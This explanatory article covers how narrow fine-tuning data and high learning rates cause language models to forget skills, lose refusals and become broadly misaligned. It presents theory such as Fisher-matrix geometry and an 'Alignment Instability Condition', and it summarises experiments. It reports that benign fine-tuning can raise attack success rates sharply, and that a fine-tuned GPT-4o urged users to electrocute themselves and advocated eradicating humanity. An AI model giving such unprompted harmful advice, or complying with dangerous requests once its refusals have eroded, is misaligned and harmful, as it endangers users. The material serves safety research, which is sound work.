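# How narrow fine-tuning data and aggressive loss minimisation weaken a language model's robustness and alignment

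## What fine-tuning changes and what it can damage

Fine-tuning means further training a neural network that has already been trained on a large body of data, usually to make it better at a particular task. Companies fine-tune language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, to answer customers, write code in a house style or summarise contracts. Fine-tuning alters the model's weights, the numbers that all its abilities depend on, so it can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Models fine-tuned on a small or one-sided set of examples have lost skills and stopped refusing dangerous requests. In some experiments, they have also started giving malicious advice on subjects that the examples never mentioned.

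### From raw text to an assistant that refuses

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights until it predicts well across a varied collection of text, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts at billions or trillions of examples. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but is poor at conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model produces "George W. Bush", then continues with web-like text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and other topics. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through later stages of training, names Bush, gives the dates of his presidency and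 stops.

Those later stages are called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference training then pushes it towards answers that people prefer, and reinforcement learning has it produce its own answers and makes the ones that score well more likely. During post-training the model also acquires alignment, which means dispositions to be honest, avoid harm and refuse dangerous requests.

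Teaching a model to refuse takes little data. Developers fine-tune on harmful queries paired with refusals, and according to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which draws on earlier work, a training mixture with about 5% of such pairs is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that the model learns to react to wording found in the harmful prompts, some of it innocent, which is why aligned models also refuse harmless questions. A behaviour that rests on few examples and partly on surface cues might well be easy to dislodge, but that is a guess that needs testing.

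### What the training objective includes

SFT takes a prompt $x$ and a target answer $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ and changes the weights $\theta$ to make that answer more probable. It does so by reducing a loss, the sum of the negative log probabilities of the target tokens, averaged over the dataset $D$:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log \pi_\theta(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})\Big]$$

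Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. For example, $\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)$ is the probability the model gives the second target token after seeing the prompt and the first target token. A token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6 to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.99 adds 0.01. Lambert explains that this is the pretraining loss with the prompt masked out, so only the answer's tokens add to it.

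The sum contains only the prompts in $D$, so it doesn't measure performance on any others. If $D$ consists of contract summaries, a change to the weights that improves summaries lowers the loss whether or not it also ruins arithmetic.

To say how far a model has moved, researchers need a distance between two sets of output probabilities, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

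$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ agree everywhere, and swapping them generally gives a different number. With the original model as $P$ and the fine-tuned one as $Q$, it measures drift. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) computes it on the new task's own prompts, so there is no need to list everything the original model could do. A model can drift without being damaged, for example by learning to open every answer with a greeting.

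Fine-tuning does not have to change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix $W$ that it adapts and trains a small addition, the product $BA$ of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, LoRA trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Even this small addition can make a model lose old abilities. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model of 205 million parameters (weights) on mathematical text and found that LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more.

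### Narrow data

Fine-tuning data are narrow, or unrepresentative, when they cover only a small part of the prompts, formats and behaviours that the model must handle in use. The most obvious case is a dataset on a single topic. By contrast, the SFT mixture of Olmo 3, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has about 2.1 million examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the breakdown, which includes 302,406 chats, 227,579 examples of tool use, 186,345 of Python programming, 99,268 of science and 10,957 from a safety dataset named CoCoNot. Even in a broad mixture, data that improve one skill can weaken another, and a single-topic dataset has no other data to offset the loss. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports trials on the earlier OLMo 2 in which adding mathematics data raised a mathematics score from 6.6 to 14.2 but lowered a score for following precise instructions from 61.7 to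 54.0. Adding instruction-following data raised the instruction score to 74.1 but lowered a coding score from 23.2 to 14.6.

Data can also be narrow in the form of its answers. Lambert describes an experiment that fine-tuned a model to navigate city streets by giving compass directions, north or east. On the same kind of route with left and right as the permitted moves, the share of steps the model chose correctly fell from 80.8% before fine-tuning to 1.3% afterwards. This is a failure of robustness, which means keeping good behaviour on inputs unlike the training data, including prompts written to defeat refusals.

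Fine-tuning data also differ in where the answers come from, which is less visible. On-policy data are answers sampled from the model being trained, so the model already found them fairly probable. Off-policy data come from people or another model, and they may be correct and well written but still very different from anything the model would have produced. SFT normally uses off-policy data, and its loss pulls the model towards them however different they are from its own answers.

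The last gap is refusals. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, study benign fine-tuning, in which the dataset contains neither harmful content nor examples of refusal. Most business datasets must look like this. A collection of contract summaries, for example, wouldn't include requests for bomb recipes, so the loss doesn't reward the model for continuing to refuse them.

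### Aggressive optimisation

In practice, "aggressive" loss minimisation means using a high learning rate (which scales the size of each weight change), training for many epochs (passes through the same examples), and choosing which checkpoint (saved version of the model) to keep based only on its score on the new task. There is no agreed threshold for what counts as aggressive.

Lambert puts SFT learning rates typically one to two orders of magnitude below those of pretraining. OLMo 2, for example, peaked at $3\times10^{-4}$ in pretraining and used $1\times10^{-5}$ for SFT. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists $2.5\times10^{-5}$ and two epochs over 2.15 million examples for its instruction-following model. Olmo 3 used rates as high as $8\times10^{-5}$, partly because each step averaged over more text, which makes updates less noisy. The same learning rate can therefore be mild in one run and disruptive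 in another, and two passes over two million varied examples are very different from ten passes over a hundred similar ones.

Developers have a financial reason to use higher learning rates. In small models, Marek and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting but proportionally increased the number of training steps, which cost money. Checkpoint selection can also favour models that have forgotten more. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model under different settings. On science questions and tool use, the SFT versions kept some of their older abilities at moderate new-task accuracy but lost them quickly as that accuracy approached its highest levels. A developer who looks only at the new-task score will choose one of these high-accuracy versions. Developers can instead choose using a held-out suite of evaluations, which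 Lambert describes as common practice, but this works only to the extent that the suite covers the abilities at risk.

Fine-tuning can cause harm even without aggressive settings. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight models for a single epoch at a learning rate of $1\times10^{-5}$ on data known to induce misbehaviour, and most of them still changed markedly on unrelated prompts. Narrow data and aggressive optimisation are separate factors, and a study that changes both at once cannot show which one caused the harm.

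### Lost skills, lost refusals and broad misalignment

Writers on fine-tuning often confuse three kinds of damage that differ in how the model behaves and how the damage can be detected.

The oldest known kind of damage is forgetting, a drop in performance on earlier abilities after training on something new. In a very simple case, Marek and colleagues trained a tiny model of two million parameters to do three-digit addition, then to reverse digits, then to sort them, then to do addition modulo 1,000. With each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed unless the researchers mixed in examples of the old tasks, a technique called replay.

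The phrase "catastrophic forgetting" goes back to work by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen in 1989. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes how they taught a small network 17 sums involving the number one, then 17 involving the number two. Within five trials of the new sums, its accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%, and by fifteen it could answer none of them. McCloskey and Cohen suspected that the cause was the single set of shared weights that also lets such networks generalise, as did Roger Ratcliff, who found the same problem independently.

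Lost refusals look quite different, because the model may remain perfectly competent. The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of a set $H$ of harmful prompts to which the model gives an answer that a judge, usually another language model, scores as unsafe:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{Judge}(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)) = \text{unsafe}\right]$$

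Guo and colleagues fine-tuned aligned models on 100 benign examples. The attack success rate rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues had reported in 2023 that benign fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety.

In broad misalignment, the model produces harm that nobody requested, and may answer an innocent question with dangerous advice. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure computer code, and it then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated the eradication of humanity, all in reply to prompts unrelated to programming. This is called emergent misalignment, and it differs from a mere loss of refusals, which leaves a model willing to explain how to build a weapon when someone asks.

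Lost capability, lost refusals and misalignment are hard to separate in measurement. A judge may mark a confused answer as harmful. Domingues and colleagues flag this problem in their own results, where Ministral-3-14B had the largest shift towards misaligned behaviour but also lost 6.67 percentage points of general capability, so part of the shift may be incompetence. Their benchmark also tracks refusals separately. This is necessary because a refusal counts as the aligned response for four of its eight behaviours, so a lost refusal can show up as misalignment.

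There is also little reason to expect different kinds of damage to rise and fall together. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compares public fine-tunes of Llama and Qwen with the models they started from. When the two families are pooled, general capability suffered the largest loss, 9.5 points for Llama and 9.2 for Qwen. Safety did not decline uniformly, since scores for avoiding excessive refusal dropped by an average of 20.1 points in the Qwen fine-tunes but improved slightly in the Llama ones.

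### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theories of forgetting start from stated assumptions and can be used to predict which quantities should matter and in which direction. Even wrong predictions can be useful. One theory attributes lost refusals to a few outlying examples in the benign data whose updates conflict with the earlier safety training. If these outliers were the only cause, data without them would be safe. But Guo and colleagues found that training on the most conflicting examples, the least conflicting examples or a random set broke refusals to a comparable degree. Conflict may therefore be enough to cause the collapse, but it is not necessary. Theory alone cannot predict the size of the loss in a particular model, where its assumptions may hold only approximately.

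For twelve of their thirteen harmful datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, under the same settings. The control models' behaviour barely shifted, so the harmful answers caused the effect. It is less clear how far this applies to other models, because the size of the effect varied widely among those tested. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 the worst attainable behaviour, the average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. They suspect that the second figure may reflect how little of that model's unusual architecture LoRA reaches. They also ran each combination only once, so it is unknown how much the results would vary between runs.

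Inspecting a model's internals can locate a change that is unclear from behaviour alone, but the results are easy to over-interpret. A common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the model's internal activations. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) describes probes that could still distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones after an attack had compromised the model. Base models without alignment training separated the same prompts almost as well, scoring 0.907 to 0.944 against 0.946 to 0.976 for their aligned counterparts (1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). The signal therefore came from pretraining and does not show that the alignment survived. Copying activations from one model into another and checking whether refusal returns, or intervening in other ways, gives stronger evidence, but this establishes a cause only for the models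 and prompts tested.

Observing production models is the only way to get evidence about the systems people actually use. It can show that a model misbehaves and how often, but rarely why, because a commercial model has been through many stages of training and sits behind filters that may hide its faults. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know little about how developers build and safeguard most of the leading models. Without the training data, or a version of the model from before the suspect stage, outsiders can seldom tell whether narrow fine-tuning caused a flaw or the flaw was already there.

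## Mathematical accounts of why training on one task changes others

Mathematical theories of fine-tuning are attempts to work out when a weight change that improves one answer will also alter others, and by how much. Much of the behaviour they describe occurs even in models small enough to solve by hand.

### Two worked examples

Take a model with two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, whose output for an input $(x_1, x_2)$ is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Earlier training has left the weights at (0, 1), so the input (0, 1) correctly gives 1. A developer now wants the input (1, 1), which currently gives 1, to give 3.

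Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. For the input (1, 1), both weights have the same effect, so they rise together until they reach (1, 2), where the output is 3. The old input (0, 1) now gives 2 instead of 1. The weights (2, 1) would have avoided this damage, because they give 3 for the new input and still give 1 for the old one. Training on both examples together reaches these weights, but training on the new example alone does not, because the loss then leaves out the old example.

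Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) work out the general case in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* When a linear model has more weights than the data can determine, gradient descent ends at the weights closest to the start that fit the new data. Here (1, 2) is 1.41 away from the start and (2, 1) is 2 away, so training reaches the harmful solution. A lower learning rate leads to the same endpoint, so this model can't explain why Marek and colleagues saw less forgetting at lower rates. Stopping early limits the damage but leaves the new task unfinished. Halfway, at (0.5, 1.5), the old output has risen to 1.5 and the new one has only reached 2.

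The amount of forgetting depends on the angle between the old and new data. Evron and colleagues assume that some single set of weights fits both tasks. They prove that forgetting is then impossible, whatever the correct answers are, only if every angle between the two sets of inputs is 0 or 90 degrees. At 90 degrees, as with the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the tasks depend on separate weights. At 0 degrees they depend on the same weights, and a solution that fits one also fits the other. After one pass through each task, the worst-case forgetting is proportional to $\cos^2\theta\,(1-\cos^2\theta)$, which peaks at 45 degrees. Partly related tasks can therefore cause the most forgetting, at least in linear models. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, but returning to the old task still reduces the forgetting. If training alternates between these two inputs, the error on the old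 one after each round falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. Evron and colleagues also construct a long sequence of tasks, without such returns, after which the model retains almost nothing of what it learned earlier.

Training in the two-weight model stops once the new answer is right, but the SFT loss has no such stopping point. Suppose a language model already gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, making it the model's first choice. Raising that probability to 0.999 cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.001 without improving accuracy. But the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which the weights control more directly, must rise from 2.2 to 6.9. This increase of 4.7 is more than twice the 2.2 needed to go from even odds to 0.9. If these log-odds came from the two-weight model, with the new prompt at (1, 1), the extra 4.7 would shift the output for the old input by about 2.4.

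Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, found that the final-layer weights of a language model kept growing as they trained it to classify text, under both full fine-tuning and LoRA. According to their derivation, this happens because scaling up the final layer makes every correct prediction more confident, which lowers the loss once the model classifies most examples correctly.

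The effect is limited because the gradient shrinks as the probability approaches 1. If the log-odds are the only thing to adjust, plain gradient descent takes nearly 100 times as long to get from 0.9 to 0.999 as from 0.5 to 0.9. Adam, an optimiser widely used for language models, slows down less because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. The effect is also limited when the data contain several different answers to the same prompt, because the loss is then lowest at a probability below 1. The effect matters most when training makes repeated passes over a small dataset with one answer per prompt.

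### Feature distortion

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) presents an influential theory of how fine-tuning damages a network internally. It studies image classifiers, which have two parts. The body converts an image into features, a list of numbers describing the image, and the head converts the features into a label. To adapt a pretrained network to new labels, developers attach a new head with random weights. They can then train the whole network (full fine-tuning) or freeze the body and train only the head (linear probing).

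Full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on test images like those in the training set, compared with 82.9% for linear probing. On images from a different source, such as photographs when the training set contained sketches, full fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and linear probing 66.2%. Linear probing was more accurate on eight of the ten datasets used for this second comparison.

Kumar and colleagues use a simplified network to explain why full fine-tuning can do worse than linear probing, which trains only the head, on unfamiliar inputs. The network's output is $f(x) = v^\top Bx$, where $B$ is the body and $v$ the head. Each gradient step changes $B$ by an amount proportional to the head, the current error and the training inputs. Features therefore change for inputs that resemble the training data, but not in directions absent from that data. The head adapts to the changed features, so it makes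 errors when an unfamiliar input produces features that have not changed. They prove that in this setting the error on unfamiliar inputs stays above a fixed level throughout training, so early stopping cannot eliminate it. In their experiments, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3% on shifted test images, against 67.1% for linear probing, even when they used those images to choose the learning rate and stopping point, which a developer could not normally do.

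Much of the problem comes from the randomly initialised head, whose early errors cause large and misleading updates to the body. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained the head first and then the whole network. This gave 85.7% accuracy on familiar images and 68.9% on shifted ones, better than training only the head or fine-tuning the whole network from the start. In one dataset, it also moved the features about twenty times less than ordinary fine-tuning. The direct evidence for distortion is weaker. The theory predicts that features move more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, and they did, but only by about 13%.

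The theory also requires good pretrained features and a large shift between training and test data. With a weaker pretrained network, full fine-tuning scored 71% on unfamiliar images, compared with 66% for linear probing. Full fine-tuning also scored higher, at 92.3% compared with 82.7%, on a test set collected in almost the same way as the training data.

Tomihari and Sato extended the analysis to Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and found that training the head first worked there too. They add that it works partly because a head with large weights can change the output a lot while the features barely move. The growth in the second worked example therefore protects the features when it happens only in the head. Large head weights also make the model overconfident, which they correct by rescaling the probabilities afterwards.

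Much of this may not carry over to chatbots. SFT normally keeps the model's existing output layer, so there is no random head to start the damage. Features still seem to change. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026), SFT quickly introduced highly specialised features that settled early in training, while reinforcement learning largely preserved the base model's representations. That fits the broad idea that fine-tuning on narrow data reshapes features, but not the specific mechanism Kumar and colleagues proved.

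### The Alignment Instability Condition

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, ask why training on harmless data, such as mathematics problems, should affect refusals at all. They treat alignment as a collection of skills, each with its own distribution $D_i$ of prompts and ideal answers. A model's utility on a skill is the average log probability it gives to the ideal answers, and the damage $\Delta u_i$ is the fall in utility after fine-tuning. If the starting model $\theta^*$ already produces exactly the ideal distribution, the damage equals a KL divergence:

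$$\Delta u_i = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_i}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

This formula uses prompts that call for the skill in question, which for refusals would be dangerous requests. Shenfeld and colleagues instead measure drift on the new task's prompts. If the new task were summarising contracts, a model could in principle drift very little on those prompts and a great deal on requests for bomb recipes.

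For a small weight change $\Delta\theta$, the damage has a simple approximate form:

$$\Delta u_i \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F_i\,\Delta\theta$$

$F_i$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a small weight change in each direction alters the model's output probabilities on the skill's prompts. Moving a distance $\delta$ along a direction with sensitivity $\lambda$ (an eigenvalue of the matrix) degrades the skill by $\frac{1}{2}\lambda\delta^2$. No term is proportional to $\delta$ because the starting model is at the best point for the skill, where the slope is zero in every direction. Guo and colleagues estimated this matrix in real models in their work on benign fine-tuning.

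Fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples can be enough to break a model's refusals, even though a random step should do little damage if only a few directions are sensitive. A random step of length $\eta$ in a model with $n$ weights causes expected damage of $\frac{\eta^2}{2n}\mathrm{Tr}(F_i)$, where the trace $\mathrm{Tr}(F_i)$ is the sum of all the sensitivities. With three billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, only about one three-millionth of the step's squared length falls in the sensitive directions on average. Springer and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning steps are not random and that the geometry changes as the weights change.

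The steps might point into the sensitive directions from the start. The distance travelled in them then grows in proportion to training time $t$, and the damage grows as $t^2$. Springer and colleagues concentrate on the less obvious case in which the first step avoids the sensitive directions and the model ends up there anyway. Writing $g$ for the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, $\nabla g$ for its matrix of second derivatives and $P_i$ for projection onto the $d$ most sensitive directions, they define an Alignment Instability Condition with three parts:

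- **Low-rank sensitivity.** The $d$ directions each have a sensitivity of at least $\lambda$, and the sensitivities of all the others add up to no more than a small number $\varepsilon$.
- **Initial orthogonality.** The first step almost misses the sensitive directions: $\|P_i\,g\| \le \varepsilon$.
- **Curvature coupling.** The path bends towards them with a strength of at least $\gamma$: $\|F_i^{1/2}P_i\,\nabla g\,g\| \ge \gamma$.

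The third part is the least intuitive, but an example with two weights shows it. Let $a$ be a safe weight and $s$ a sensitive one, both starting at 0, and let the fine-tuning loss near the start be $-a - c\,a\,s$, where $c$ is a positive constant. At the start, changing $s$ does not affect the loss, so training only increases $a$. Once $a$ is above zero, raising $s$ also lowers the loss, and this effect grows with $a$. After a short time $t$, $a$ is about $t$ and $s$ is about $ct^2/2$. The damage, $\frac{1}{2}\lambda s^2$, is then about $\lambda c^2t^4/8$.

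The general result has the same shape. During early training, the distance moved in the sensitive directions, weighted by sensitivity, is at least about $\gamma t^2/2$, and putting this into the damage formula gives

$$\Delta u_i \gtrsim \tfrac{1}{8}\gamma^2t^4$$

(Springer and colleagues multiply by $\lambda$ again in their statement of the law, although $\gamma$ already includes the sensitivity.) Doubling the training time multiplies this lower bound by 16, compared with 4 when the overlap is there from the start. Such a curve stays flat for a while and then rises steeply, and Springer and colleagues use this to explain why refusals seem to collapse suddenly. Overlap that develops during training would also undermine defences that block movement along sensitive directions measured only before training. The defender would have to keep updating the measurement.

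### What the experiments tested

Springer and colleagues first estimated Fisher matrices for the individual weight matrices of two small chat models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They used 100 safe answers and compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers. A few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest, as they must be if sensitivity is low-rank. The sample size partly guarantees this result, because if each answer contributes one gradient, the matrix can have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues out of 4,096.

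They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets, gave them 520 harmful requests, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rate their answers from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful).

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random general instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
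| 100 random school mathematics problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 general instructions selected to break safety | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky advice about money | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad advice about health | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Two of the Llama runs under LoRA did no measurable harm, although Springer and colleagues write that all the fine-tuning increased harmfulness. Both runs scored 1.10, against 1.11 for the untouched model. Training on school mathematics did severe harm to Qwen and very little to Llama. The learning rates may be part of the reason. Qwen's was $1\times10^{-4}$ and Llama's $5\times10^{-5}$, ten and five times the rate that OLMo 2 used for SFT. Both rates were aggressive, and the model trained at the higher one suffered more damage from the harmless data.

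Springer and colleagues connected the harm to the theory by computing an overlap score for each run, putting the actual weight change into the quadratic formula. With full fine-tuning, the harmful and bad-advice datasets generally scored higher than the harmless ones. The exception was the selected general instructions, which did damage but did not score clearly higher than the harmless sets. Under LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA shifts the model's dominant directions, so a Fisher matrix from before training becomes a poor guide.

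The overlap score is useful evidence for the quadratic formula but much weaker evidence for the rest of the theory. Because the score depends on the length of the weight change as well as its direction, a dataset that pushes the model further will tend to score higher. It also requires the weights after fine-tuning, so a developer can calculate it before running any safety tests but not before training. The score can't show whether the model curved into the sensitive directions or moved straight into them, because both paths could produce the same score. Springer and colleagues never measured the coupling strength $\gamma$, which they say would take too much computation, and they did not check whether damage grows as the fourth power of time.

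### How far the assumptions hold

The theory assumes a model that is already optimal for every alignment skill, which real models are not. Springer and colleagues show that a weaker assumption is enough: the damage from any small weight change must be at least the value given by the quadratic formula, minus a small error. But this still rules out any small change that would improve the skill, because the damage would then be negative. Developers balance refusals against helpfulness, so a released model could probably refuse more reliably with slightly different weights. In such a model, fine-tuning might at first improve or harm safety in direct proportion to how far the weights move, and the fourth-power term would be a minor correction.

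The law also covers only a limited stretch of training. If the first step overlaps slightly with the sensitive directions, the bound is uninformative until the effect of curvature exceeds that overlap. Later in training, the approximations break down. The published proof also has a gap. It includes an error term that can grow as $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small, so the fourth-power bound doesn't follow without a further condition that limits the error. An appendix extends the result to sensitive directions that rotate during training, but only if the coupling is strong enough to outweigh the rotation.

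Springer and colleagues call the loss of alignment "structurally inevitable" when their condition holds, but nobody has yet shown that it holds for a particular chatbot and dataset. In the two-weight example, the problem disappears when $c$ is zero.

*A Step Towards Forgetting* (Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson, 2026) measured how much curvature contributes to forgetting. The researchers trained language models with 135 to 600 million parameters to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and then to classify news by topic. For a sample of individual updates, they compared the actual change in the old task's loss with the change predicted from the slope alone. Across two of the model families, 19 of the updates that passed their numerical checks caused a large rise in the old task's loss. The slope accounted for most of the rise in 17 of them, and curvature substantially amplified the rise in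 the other two.

This is compatible with Springer and colleagues' account because the two measurements concern different timescales. A path can bend gradually over a hundred updates while each single update remains nearly straight. Once the path has turned towards a sensitive direction, the slope there predicts the damage from the next step. Ruscio and colleagues' result suggests that a developer who kept re-measuring the slope during training would predict most of the large losses before they happened, at least in small classifiers with one-word answers.

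Their work also exposes something that the theory leaves out. Springer and colleagues assume that each step follows the current gradient, whereas Adam mixes the current gradient with a fading average of earlier ones. Ruscio and colleagues split the old task's loss into two parts:

$$-\log p(y\mid x) = -\log p(y\mid x,\,Y\in S) \;-\; \log p(S\mid x)$$

Here $S$ is the set of answers used in the old task. The first term is high when the model confuses the old answers with each other, and the second is high when it assigns most of its probability to words outside the set. The second term rose in all 18 runs, while the first fell in 16. After training on one version of the new task, none of the three Pythia models ranked the correct old answer first in any test case. Yet when the choice was restricted to the two old answers, they were right 63% to 81% of the time, compared with about 50% for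 guessing. A good part of the apparent loss of knowledge was therefore due to the models no longer answering in the old form.

In the 13 runs replayed update by update, the stored gradients pushed probability away from the old answers overall, and the current gradient pushed it back. Clearing the stored gradients partway through training lowered the final loss on the old task in all six combinations of model and random seed tested with Adam. For Pythia, though, the advantage nearly disappeared among models that had learned the new task equally well, so slower learning of the new task explains much of it.

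### Bounds on the trade-off between safety and capability

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds for two approaches developers can take, adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data and limiting how far the weights move. In the paper, the safety gap $G_s$ is the amount by which the model's loss on the original alignment data exceeds the lowest possible loss on that data. The capability gap $G_f$ is the same quantity for the new task's data.

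For the first approach, the developer usually lacks the original alignment data and must use a substitute. Training minimises the loss on the new task plus $\beta$ times the loss on the substitute, so a larger $\beta$ puts more weight on safety. The best solution to this combined problem satisfies

$$G_s = O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\right) + O\big(\|\hat D - D_s\|_{TV}\big) + O\big(\mathbb{E}\,\|\mu_s-\hat\mu\|_{TV}\big) + O\big(\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu_s\,\|\,\hat\mu)\big)$$

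$D_s$ and $\mu_s$ are the original prompts and answers, $\hat D$ and $\hat\mu$ are the substitutes, TV stands for total variation (another distance between distributions), and $O(\cdot)$ means at most a constant times the quantity inside. Raising $\beta$ shrinks only the first term. The others depend on how closely the substitute resembles the original data, so if the safety data is poorly matched, the bound stays above zero however much emphasis that data gets. The answers matter as well as the prompts. If every substitute answer is the same stock refusal and the original answers varied, the last term is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. These are upper limits, so dissimilar safety data may still work better than the bound guarantees.

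The cost to the new task has its own bound:

$$G_f \le \beta\sum_{x} \hat D(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat\mu(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x)\big)$$

The sum covers only prompts that appear in both the safety data and the task data, and $\mu_f$ stands for the task's answers. If no prompt appears in both, the sum is zero and there is no trade-off between safety and task performance. This is consistent with the first worked example, where two different inputs interfered with each other, because Chen and colleagues describe the best solution to the joint problem, the equivalent of (2, 1), and assume a model flexible enough to represent it. Their result supports mixing in safety data, but it doesn't cover a model trained on the new task alone.

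They tested these ideas on Llama-2-7B, using general instructions in place of safety data. They first trained the model on Orca, a collection of instructions with answers written by GPT-4, then used LoRA to fine-tune it on other tasks while mixing in various substitutes for Orca. Two substitutes had identical prompts, but one had answers from GPT-4 and the other had answers from an older OpenAI model. The GPT-4 answers preserved the Orca behaviour better at every non-zero penalty strength, and Orca itself preserved it best. Performance on the new task suffered least when that task was code editing, which has little in common with Orca's prompts. These results agree with the bounds, but the experiment measured loss on ordinary instructions and did not test whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

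In the second approach, the developer keeps the weights within a distance $r$ of the aligned model $\theta_s$. The safety gap can then grow by at most $L_s r$, where $L_s$ is the maximum rate at which the loss on the alignment data can change in that neighbourhood. This needs no safety data and doesn't assume that the aligned model is optimal. The bound for the new task guarantees an improvement that depends on how steep the task's loss is at the starting point. As published, the guaranteed improvement doesn't shrink with $r$, but the proof only works if $r$ is large enough to allow a full step down that slope. If $r$ is smaller, the same argument guarantees an improvement of only $r$ times half the steepness.

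Distance is also a crude measure of danger, since $L_s$ has to allow for the worst direction. In the two-weight model, the harmless solution (2, 1) is further from the start than the harmful one (1, 2), so a distance limit of 1.5 would permit the harmful solution and exclude the harmless one. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a distance penalty could keep the alignment loss low, but the model learned less of the new task than it did with substitute safety data.

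## Experiments on lost general skills

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can make a language model lose some of its general skills, and researchers disagree about why. Some think the cause is training on off-policy answers, which come from people or another model, while others point to the training settings, especially the learning rate. If off-policy answers are the cause, developers should train on answers sampled from the model itself, which takes extra computation. Ordinary SFT at a lower learning rate may be enough if the problem is the settings.

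### SFT compared with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a natural comparison because it trains on the model's own answers. Shenfeld and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model sampled several answers to each prompt, and a checker scored each answer 1 for success or 0 for failure. Training then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely, with no penalty for drifting from the original model.

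They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use (choosing the right software call). For SFT, the mathematics answers came from DeepSeek R1 and the chemistry answers from GPT-4o. They measured lost skills with six benchmarks unrelated to these tasks: HellaSwag and WinoGrande (common sense), TruthfulQA (resisting popular falsehoods), MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects), IFEval (following precise instructions) and HumanEval (Python programming). They also taught OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, to pick up a can in simulation, and checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

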